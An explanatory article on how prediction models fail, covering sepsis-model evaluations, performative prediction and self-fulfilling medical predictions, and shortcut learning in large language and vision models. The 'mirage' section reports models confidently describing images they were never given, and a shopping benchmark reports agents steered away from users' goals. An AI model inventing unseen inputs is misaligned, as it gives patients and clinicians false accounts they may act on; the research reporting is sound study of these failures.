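- Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training at three hospitals in the Boston area.

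| Test | Hospital encounters | AUC per encounter | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The revised model is clearly better. On the same patients, Wong, Currey and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Epic changed the definition, the inputs and the type of model together, so it is less clear which change was responsible. The version without local training did about as well as the tuned ones, but it was tested on different patients, so the comparison gives little evidence about the value of tuning.

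Hospitals still cannot assume that a score means the same thing everywhere. In the four-system test, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of cases, and another needed 37. A patient with a score of 25 would trigger an alert in the first system but not the second.

The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. A per-encounter AUC uses a patient's highest score, but staff see many scores and have to decide each time whether to act. When Tuttle and colleagues judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

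Dutta and colleagues also found that results depended on how sepsis was defined. Among the same patients, 5,832 encounters met the Sepsis-3 definition, but only 2,366 met the one used for hospital quality reporting. The model's AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions. For Sepsis-3, it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when the researchers used only predictions made before the first order for a lactic acid blood test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

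As of August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the revised model, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original.

### Why such failures are often silent

A model calculates its confidence from the relationships in its training data, so its confidence can stay high after those relationships change. This happened when the marker lost its meaning at the second hospital. In the label-shift example, a model that gives each alarm a probability would still give 69 percent after the true figure had fallen to 16 percent.

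People notice some failures because of the extra work they create, as the Michigan nurses did, but missed cases create no alerts. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 patients are sick and the model's sensitivity falls from 90 to 60 percent. The number of missed patients rises from 20 to 80, but total alarms fall only from 1,160 to 1,100, a drop of about 5 percent that hardly anyone on a ward would notice.

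Finding the patients a model missed requires knowing the true outcomes, which may arrive late or never. Doctors can often be certain about sepsis only afterwards, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome needed to check it.

Some outcomes never enter the records. Wong, Currey and colleagues identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, so their count excludes patients whose sepsis nobody treated. If the model and the staff both missed a case, the case would appear in the data as a correct negative prediction.

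Getting outcome data quickly helps only if someone compares it with the predictions and acts on the difference. The CDC published its flu figures within about two weeks, yet Google Flu Trends overestimated flu for two years. Its errors were easy to detect because one week's error helped predict the next week's.

The evaluation period also affects how accurate a model appears. Over the whole 2009 pandemic, the original Flu Trends model had a correlation of 0.91 with the CDC's figures, about the same as in earlier years. Because the second wave was much larger, it dominated the calculation and hid the model's failure in the first months of the pandemic, when an early warning would have been most useful.

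## When using the system changes the correlations it relies on

A hospital that acts on a risk score changes how it treats patients, and this can change the outcomes the score is meant to predict. The model's training data record how patients fared under the old treatment, so its predictions can become wrong as soon as the hospital starts using it. This is less of a problem for published estimates of flu activity, which have little effect on how many people catch flu.

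### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients, since outpatient care is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one program learned the surprising rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

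The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors thought these patients probably also sought help sooner, because they pay more attention to their breathing. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk than other patients.

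The invented figures below show what could happen if a hospital followed such a model. The hospital used to admit everyone and put patients with asthma in intensive care. It now admits only patients whose predicted risk of death is above 10 percent.

| | Patients | Predicted risk | Deaths if the hospital admits everyone | Deaths if it follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asthma** | 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 200 |
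| **No asthma** | 9,000 | 11% | 990 | 990 |
| **Total** | 10,000 | | 1,040 | 1,190 |

The predictions are right for the old practice, and external validation at another hospital with the same practice would confirm them. But the original hospital needed to know how many patients with asthma would die without admission, and every asthma patient in its records had been admitted.

The same model can be suitable for a different use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the original pneumonia model correct for a health insurer but in need of repair before it guides treatment. An insurer estimating its costs wants to know what happens under the care patients already receive.

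The most accurate model in the 1990s project was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset. Logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a visible weight, scored 0.77, but the researchers chose it for use on patients. Both models had learned that asthma lowered risk, and in the logistic regression the researchers could simply change the weight for asthma. They also knew ways to correct how the network handled asthma, but they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received especially intensive care, the network might have recommended sending them home.

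Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people could still read, using data on 14,199 of the project's patients. It showed the asthma pattern again and also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. A readable model lets a doctor notice such patterns, but it doesn't show what the risk would be without the extra care, so the doctor needs another source for the corrected figure.

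### Retraining on the model's own effects

The hospital in the table would eventually notice that 20 percent of its patients with asthma were dying, instead of the predicted 5 percent. If it retrained the model on its latest patients, the new model would predict 20 percent, and the hospital would go back to admitting patients with asthma. Their death rate would fall to 5 percent, and after the next retraining the hospital would send them home again. No prediction can be right, because any figure up to 10 percent leads to a death rate of 20 percent, and any higher figure leads to one of 5 percent.

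Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a theory of such feedback. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ be the adjustable numbers that define a model, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. Ordinary training assumes a single fixed distribution. Here, each round of retraining finds the model with the lowest average loss on the data produced by the previous one:

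$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here, t is the round number, z is an example with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, which means it is optimal for the data it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. As an invented example, suppose 20 percent of a group of applicants would default at the standard interest rate. The bank raises the interest rate in line with the predicted risk p, and the default rate becomes 20 percent plus 0.6 times p. The bank first predicts 20 percent, and 32 percent default. It retrains and predicts 32 percent, and 39 percent default. With further retraining, the predicted and actual default rates both settle at 50 percent.

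Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The three symbols have the following meanings:

- **ε, the sensitivity,** limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. The measure of difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one distribution into the other.
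- **β, the smoothness,** limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change as the model or the data change.
- **γ, the strong convexity,** is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss is shaped like a steep bowl, so a small change in the data moves its lowest point only slightly.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of this research, states that each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Suppose the bank measures loss by the squared difference between its prediction and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0. Then β and γ are both 2, and since ε is 0.6, the distance shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18 and then to 10.8.

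If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. The hospital example violates the sensitivity condition, because moving a prediction from just below 10 percent to just above it completely changes a patient's treatment. Thresholds like this are common. The theorem also doesn't cover deep neural networks, whose loss is not strongly convex in their weights.

Even when retraining settles, it may settle on a bad model. The bank's predictions now match the default rate exactly, but 30 of every 50 defaults happen only because of the higher interest. The bank cannot discover this by retraining, because it no longer has any applicants at the standard rate.

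The stable model may not have the smallest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues define performative risk as a model's average loss on the data it produces itself. For the bank, this is 0.25 at the stable prediction of 50 percent, the highest value any prediction could give. A prediction of 0 percent would keep interest at the standard rate and give a performative risk of 0.20. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves more generally that a problem's only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model.

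Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. This is reassuring if the model has little influence on outcomes, but for the bank the maximum distance is 1.2, which is larger than the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1.

Performative risk also does not measure what happens to the applicants. A prediction of 100 percent would give the bank the same error of 0.20 as a prediction of 0 percent, but 80 percent of applicants would default instead of 20 percent. A bank that cared only about prediction error would have no reason to prefer either prediction.

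The theory assumes that the data depend only on the current model, so using the same model at two different times must produce the same data. This is doubtful for loans, because a default caused by last year's interest rate stays on a borrower's record. The theory covers people who change their data to get a better score, a case of Goodhart's law. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation of credit scoring, applicants could alter details such as their number of open credit lines without becoming more likely to repay.

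### Harmful models that stay accurate

In the asthma example, the hospital would at least see deaths rise above the predictions in the group it had stopped admitting. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients while its AUC stays the same or improves. Their hypothetical example concerns radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer:

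1. A medical centre treats all of these patients, but wants to treat fewer because radiotherapy has side effects.
2. It trains a model to predict six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival.
3. The centre decides to treat only the patients with the best predicted survival, on the assumption that the side effects are worthwhile for them. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours.
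4. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients it helped.
5. Those patients now die sooner, while the others do as well as before. The difference between the groups grows, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than it used to.

The following invented numbers assume that radiotherapy has no effect on survival with slow-growing tumours:

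| | Six-month survivors when everyone receives radiotherapy | Six-month survivors when the centre follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| **1,000 patients with slow-growing tumours** | 600 | 600 |
| **1,000 patients with fast-growing tumours** | 400 | 200 |
| **AUC of the model** | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Two hundred more patients die within six months. The AUC rises by 0.11 because the model's ranking is right more often when patients with a poor outlook do even worse.

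Checking calibration, meaning whether predicted percentages match the actual ones, would reveal a change, because the model predicted 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20 percent now survive. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a calibrated model stays calibrated after the centre adopts it only if it changes nobody's treatment or changes it only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model would therefore also lose its calibration, so the loss alone does not show whether patients are better or worse off.

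Retraining would make the harm harder to see. The new model would correctly predict 20 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre would keep withholding their treatment. The model would be stable and calibrated, with an AUC of 0.71. Staff would have to compare survival with the older records to discover the harm.

A helpful model can look worse after a hospital adopts it. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks and become harder to tell apart from low-risk patients. The AUC falls because the treatment worked, so withdrawing the model for this reason would be a mistake. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could explain results such as the low AUC of Epic's sepsis model at Michigan, but they give no evidence that it does.

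Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and an old policy of treating either everyone or no one. In simulations, they found harmful models with a rising AUC even when treatment effects were not extreme. These results don't measure how many hospitals use such models, but doctors do sometimes withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients treatment that is unlikely to help them.

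Self-fulfilling predictions can also stop doctors from learning that a treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10 percent. If the machines improved enough to save some of these patients, the hospital would not find out, because it would no longer be using ECMO on them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that learning suffers even when the patient would have died with treatment, since a death after doctors withhold treatment seems to confirm the prediction whether or not treatment would have worked.

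*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* discusses a partial remedy, which is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from, and it works only if some patients predicted to do poorly still receive treatment. Those patients may also be unusual, because their doctors presumably had a reason to ignore the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen clinicians and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after adoption is weaker, because other things at the hospital may have changed at the same time.

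### When a forecast is enough

Some decisions don't affect the outcome being forecast. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, compare someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella with someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. The first person needs only a forecast of rain, whereas the second needs to know whether dancing causes rain. If X₀ is the decision, Y is the outcome and π is the payoff, the effect of the decision on the payoff has two parts:

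$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}}_{\text{causation}}$$

The prediction part is how much the decision is worth for a given outcome, such as the value of an umbrella when it rains. The causation part is how much the decision changes the outcome, multiplied by the value of that change. This part is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain. For pneumonia, it is the main reason to admit a patient, so a forecast alone is not enough to decide whom to admit.

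Kleinberg and colleagues argue that many important policy decisions resemble the umbrella example. Their main example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. Recovery takes months, so they treat an operation as futile if the patient dies within a year. Using data on patients who had surgery in 2010, they trained a model to predict death between one and twelve months after the operation. Among the 1 percent of patients with the highest predicted risk, 43.5 percent died in that period.

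They estimated that reallocating operations from the riskiest 10 percent of patients to other eligible patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. To keep this close to a pure forecasting problem, they excluded deaths in the first month, which the surgery might have caused. They also checked whether riskier patients might benefit more from surgery, and found no significant difference in signs of need such as doctor visits for joint pain.

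These checks make the example fairly convincing as a forecasting problem, but the forecast doesn't settle whether the change is acceptable. The change would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would not have died, nearly four for every futile operation avoided.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) doubt that many real decisions resemble the umbrella example. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They found 47 likely examples and studied eight closely, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child maltreatment investigations. They identified seven recurring flaws. Several of these, such as poor proxies and distribution shift, also appear in other uses of machine learning.

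Their most direct reply to Kleinberg and colleagues is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A college might correctly predict that two students will drop out, one because of poor grades and the other because of moving to another city. Extra teaching could help only the first, but a risk score would treat them alike. A decision can also change the outcome, since setting higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. And a system built around predictions can narrow the options, for instance by leading a court to focus on whom to detain instead of how to help people attend their hearings.

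Wang and colleagues report finding no case in which one could identify the best intervention without a causal model. That is a demanding standard, because a forecast can improve on current practice without identifying the best policy. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate that an algorithm could help judges reduce crime while reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. Such estimates depend on what detained defendants would have done if released, which nobody observed. The researchers stress the need for unbiased estimates of these missing outcomes.

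Later work has brought the two sides closer. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimate that algorithms used in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education bring large benefits at no net cost to the government, but they call for more development and careful evaluation and do not conclude that governments should necessarily expand these programmes. The 2023 draft by Wang and colleagues called predictive optimization "presumptively illegitimate", but the abstract of the 2024 journal version omits the phrase. Wang and all three co-authors, as well as Perdomo, also contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

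Ludwig and colleagues see the estimated benefits as a reason to invest in more such tools and test them. But Wang and colleagues want developers to justify a tool before anyone uses it to make decisions about people, so that the people affected don't have to prove that it harmed them.

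## Whether large general-purpose models still rely on shortcuts

Most of the models discussed so far do one job, such as reading X-rays or predicting sepsis. Developers now often start from a general-purpose language model instead, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. Many of these are multimodal, meaning they also accept images. Their broad training could plausibly remove learned shortcuts, since a network trained on images of cows on beaches, in barns and in cartoons gains little by using grass to identify them.

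But some misleading cues hold across nearly all the available data, however much a developer collects. A model trained on the web has also probably seen many of its test questions, so it could keep using a shortcut without scoring lower. Tests published between 2024 and 2026 suggest that broad training and longer reasoning make many shortcuts rarer, but that high scores on standard tests often hide those that remain. Nearly all the language models in these tests now have stronger successors. By November 2026 the leading models were OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4.

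### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Questions about geography often share a grammatical form, as in "Where is Paris located?" A model could learn to connect that form with countries, and would then need only the word "Paris" to answer "France". In an extreme example from *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with a similar grammatical pattern.

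To study the effect under controlled conditions, they used OLMo-2, a family of open language models already trained on about 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained the models further on 21,606 sentences in which each type of fact, such as a city's country or a book's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. Every sentence said only that two things were related, so the wording gave no hint of the topic. They then tested each fact in its usual pattern and in a pattern from another topic. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

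| Change to the sentence | Usual pattern | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced with synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced with opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Same meaning, new grammar | 84% | 50% |

Moving a fact into another subject's pattern reduced the model's accuracy by more than half, although the meaning was the same. Reversing the meaning of key words within the usual pattern had almost no effect on accuracy. Random words usually did reduce accuracy sharply, so the nonsense question about Paris is not typical. Larger models were not less affected, since the drop in the first row was 51 percentage points for the smallest model and 54 for the largest.

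A model with very broad training can therefore learn a new shortcut from a small set of later examples. Because the researchers had deliberately built this correlation into the examples, they also looked for the effect in models as released. When GPT-4o judged whether tweets were positive or negative, it scored 69 percent with instructions reworded in familiar patterns and 36 percent with instructions reworded in unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o mini fell from 100 to 44 percent, while Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 33 percent.

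The results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 are weaker evidence. Shaib and colleagues call them speculative because they don't know whether those models trained on the instructions in question. They counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with its original wording, and unfamiliar if not. A model that fails on one wording will often fail on a synonym of it, so this method produces part of the drop. They did not test reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering.

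### Medical exams without the right answer or the image

Language models now score very highly on multiple-choice medical exams. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these scores depended on recognising a familiar answer. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" and kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now correct.

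All six models did worse on the new version. The two reasoning models lost the least, with DeepSeek-R1 falling from 93 to 84 percent and OpenAI's o3-mini from 96 to 79 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each lost 26 to 38 percentage points, and Llama ended at 43 percent.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed. But the new questions are harder, because choosing "none" requires ruling out every alternative, whereas a doctor can choose a familiar treatment by recognising it as the best one listed. Doctors might lose marks too, and the researchers did not test any. The gap between the reasoning models and the others is better evidence, since all six faced the same change.

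Removing an image is a cleaner test, because some questions should then become impossible. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. They selected 175 questions based on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. Each had five options, so random guessing scores 20 percent. GPT-5's results were:

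| Version of the questions | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options in a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced with irrelevant ones | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5 did nearly twice as well as chance on the original questions. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the wrong options, so its guesses must have depended on which options appeared together. It may have memorised some questions from the web, or learned which diagnoses exam writers tend to list beside the correct one. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent without images because it usually refused to answer. The researchers counted these refusals as failures, although refusing is the right response when a patient's scan is missing.

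GPT-5 also used the images when it had them, as the second column shows. In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. They interpret this as reliance on memorised links between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. However, if GPT-5 had repeated its old answers, it could have scored at most 16.7 percent, so it must have followed the new image in many cases.

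*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on six widely used benchmarks with the images removed. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal scores on average. This figure overstates how much the models could work out from the text, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model normally scores 80 percent on four-option questions, random guessing would score 25 percent, which is about 31 percent of its normal score.

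The models also often described images that nobody had given them. The researchers call this a mirage. In a separate test with questions from 20 fields, all the leading models they tried confidently described missing images more than 60 percent of the time on average. When asked to diagnose missing scans and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result, so a patient whose upload failed could receive a diagnosis of melanoma.

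Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The benchmark must contain strong cues unrelated to lungs. A high score on it is therefore no evidence that larger models read the X-rays, though this result does not show that they use the same cues when given the images.

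Asking a model to guess is a common way to find such questions, but it misses many of them. GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when the researchers told it there was no image and asked for its best guess than when they let it assume there was one. Mirages also remain common. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found rates of 57 to 75 percent across 14 vision-language models.

### Irrelevant details that change the answer

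A model can also go wrong by responding to information that should make no difference. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) describes how researchers tested 16 proprietary, open-source and specialist medical models on MedGuard, a set of 1,000 questions. In one part, they wrote patient cases that differed only in sex, race or ethnicity and asked the models to predict either the risk of death or the cost of care. A model passed if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5.

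A model that predicts lower costs for Black patients than for equally ill White patients may be accurate, because Obermeyer and colleagues found such a difference. The results on mortality are harder to defend, because the models sometimes emphasised different parts of an identical medical history depending on the patient's background. This raised some risk estimates and lowered others.

Five medical professionals answered 200 of the MedGuard questions and did better on average than the four models compared with them. Telling the models to behave safely improved their performance only slightly and inconsistently.

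Average accuracy can hide this kind of instability. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured the effect of adding irrelevant text to questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point at any level of reasoning effort, yet individual answers flipped. If irrelevant text makes five of 100 answers wrong and corrects five others, the average stays the same, and a developer who compares only averages would miss that ten answers depended on text that should not matter.

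### Recognising objects by shape

ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026), a report on a large comparison of people and neural networks, notes that people recognise a cat from a rough silhouette. Biyu He's group at New York University published the comparison in *iScience* on September 17, 2026. The researchers separately altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of pictured objects, according to *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026). When only the overall shape was useful, each of the more than 200 networks did worse than people.

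This fits the older result with the cat in elephant skin and covers far more networks. Relying on texture becomes a problem when fog or a poor camera removes the detail.

Voss reports that the researchers consider the gap structural and do not think more data or larger models would close it. Their main explanation, however, is that large collections of photographs teach networks to prefer texture, and they suggest training on artificial images that emphasise shape as one remedy. If that worked, the kind of data would be a large part of the problem, even if the amount was not. The comparison shows that the gap is widespread among existing networks, but not that it is unavoidable.

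### Whether a model has learned how its world works

Someone who has only memorised routes through a city cannot get around a closed road the way someone with a mental map can. Researchers call an AI system's equivalent of this map a world model, an internal representation of the things its data describe and how they fit together.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on directions for taxi rides in New York City. The transformers almost always produced a legal next turn. The researchers also compared pairs of routes. If two routes end at the same junction, a model with a correct map should allow the same onward journeys after both. If they end at different junctions, it should distinguish the routes. The transformers often failed these tests, and the map implied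 by their directions contained streets that do not exist. Closing 1 percent of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent.

The transformers trained on random routes learned better maps than those trained on efficient ones, probably because random routes include turns that a sensible driver would never take. This supports training on varied data, but it also shows that recordings of what competent people normally do may not be varied enough.

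In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law they implied changed depending on which solar systems were sampled. The transformer had apparently learned regularities that worked only for orbits, rather than Newton's law, which accounts for both orbits and forces.

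Both experiments used fairly small networks with a single kind of data. A general-purpose language model has been trained on maps and physics textbooks, so it may do better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined such models on games whose rules players must discover by trying things out. Its most common finding was "true local effect, false world model". For example, a model would correctly identify that an action rotated an object but misinterpret how the game worked. The models had to learn a world during the test, which is harder than using one they have already learned.

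*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLadder, a popular test of causal reasoning. A program writes CLadder's questions, so developers can produce new ones that no model has memorised. Each question describes which variables affect which others, gives some probabilities, and asks for a yes-or-no answer.

The program also introduces unintended patterns. Many questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment and then ask whether the treatment would increase it. Anyone can answer these by comparing two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". For one type of question, the answer depends only on whether the question contains "not". To measure how well such patterns alone predict the answers, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on features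 such as the question's length, the order of its numbers and the presence of certain words. They tested language models and the random forest on both CLadder and CounterBench, a similar test from another group. Random guessing scores about 50 percent on each.

| | CLadder | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning | 84.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.5% | 52.1% |
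| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | 50.3% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 79.1% |

When researchers deleted the description of which variables affect which, along with the other background, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted probabilities needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but almost always got it wrong after "hard" was removed from "hard-working".

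This is strong evidence that CLadder does not measure causal reasoning reliably. It is less clear what the models are doing. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by nine points, which is hard to explain if the model only matched surface patterns. Oddly, GPT-5.6 Sol scored barely higher on CounterBench than GPT-3.5, a far weaker model that scored 48.6 percent. The required one-word answer or the wording of the questions may partly explain this. Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same public data, which would at least show how high a model can score from surface patterns alone.

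### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Many new robots use vision-language-action models. To build one, developers take a model already trained on images and text and train it further on recordings of a robot doing tasks. They hope the robot will gain the original model's broad language ability.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested this with two simulated tasks that involved picking up a bowl. During training, each task always came with its own camera angle, so a robot could tell which task to do from the angle alone. The researchers then gave the instruction for one task with the camera angle of the other. With the largest difference in angle, the results were:

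| Model | Success with the usual angle | Success with the swapped angle | Attempted the task matching the angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| π0.5 | 66% | 0% | 100% |
| MiniVLA | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |

Three of the models ignored the instruction almost completely. SmolVLA did not rely on the camera angle but still failed nine times out of ten, so avoiding a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a robot can do the task. Because all the models were trained on the same recordings, the recordings alone did not determine the outcome.

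A better general-purpose model was not necessarily less prone to shortcuts. The researchers rebuilt SmolVLA around Qwen2.5-VL, which had the highest scores on standard vision and language tests of the models they compared, but the rebuilt model often followed the camera angle and rarely succeeded. They also blocked different sources of information inside the networks and found that, in the early layers, the image pushed every model they analysed towards the wrong task. Later layers in SmolVLA used the instruction to correct this, but the correction was weak or absent in the models that took the shortcut.

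The researchers also trained a physical robot to place a cup on the left or right. In training, purple cups always went left and green cups right. When they swapped the colours, SmolVLA never followed the colour, and a version built on an older vision-language model followed it in 17.5 percent of trials. They then repeated the training with a blue towel behind the robot's workspace whenever the cup was purple. The rate rose to 27.5 percent for SmolVLA and 100 percent for the other version.

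These tests involved only two tasks at a time, and it would be harder for a robot trained on hundreds to identify each one from the scene. They also did not include π0.7, a newer and larger model from the company that makes π0. But they show why broad initial training may not prevent a model from learning shortcuts when it is later trained on narrower data. For example, a company that adapts a general model to its own warehouse will often have recordings from only a few camera positions.

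### Evidence that the gaps are shrinking

Newer models do better on several tests of this kind. *CAVEAT* (2026) measured how often AI agents made the best purchase in a simulated shop designed to steer them towards other products. With little reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 never did, while GPT-5.5 did so in 11.7 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7 percent. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90 percent. The models still did worse than on the same decisions without steering. Resisting steering differs from avoiding a learned shortcut, but both require a model to set aside a cue irrelevant to the user's goal.

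More reasoning does not help every model resist false information. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) added false medical claims to questions. For one type of claim, reasoning reduced the rate at which GPT-5.4 was misled from 39.6 to 36.1 percent, and it also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 slightly. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the rate from 61.7 to 65.0 percent. The rate for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 37.5 to 54.0 percent, even though reasoning improved its answers to the ordinary questions. A longer chain of reasoning apparently gives some models more opportunity to build on a false premise.

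Broad training has a clearer advantage when a task is new. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models could judge if medical images lined up correctly, which trained people normally check by eye. The leading general models can now do this effectively without special training. Smaller models trained for the task matched or beat them on familiar images but did much worse in unseen settings. A hospital with many types of scanner might therefore do better with the general model, even if the specialised one scored higher on the test. Gu and colleagues likewise found modest gains with each generation of models, even after removing the easy cues from medical exams.

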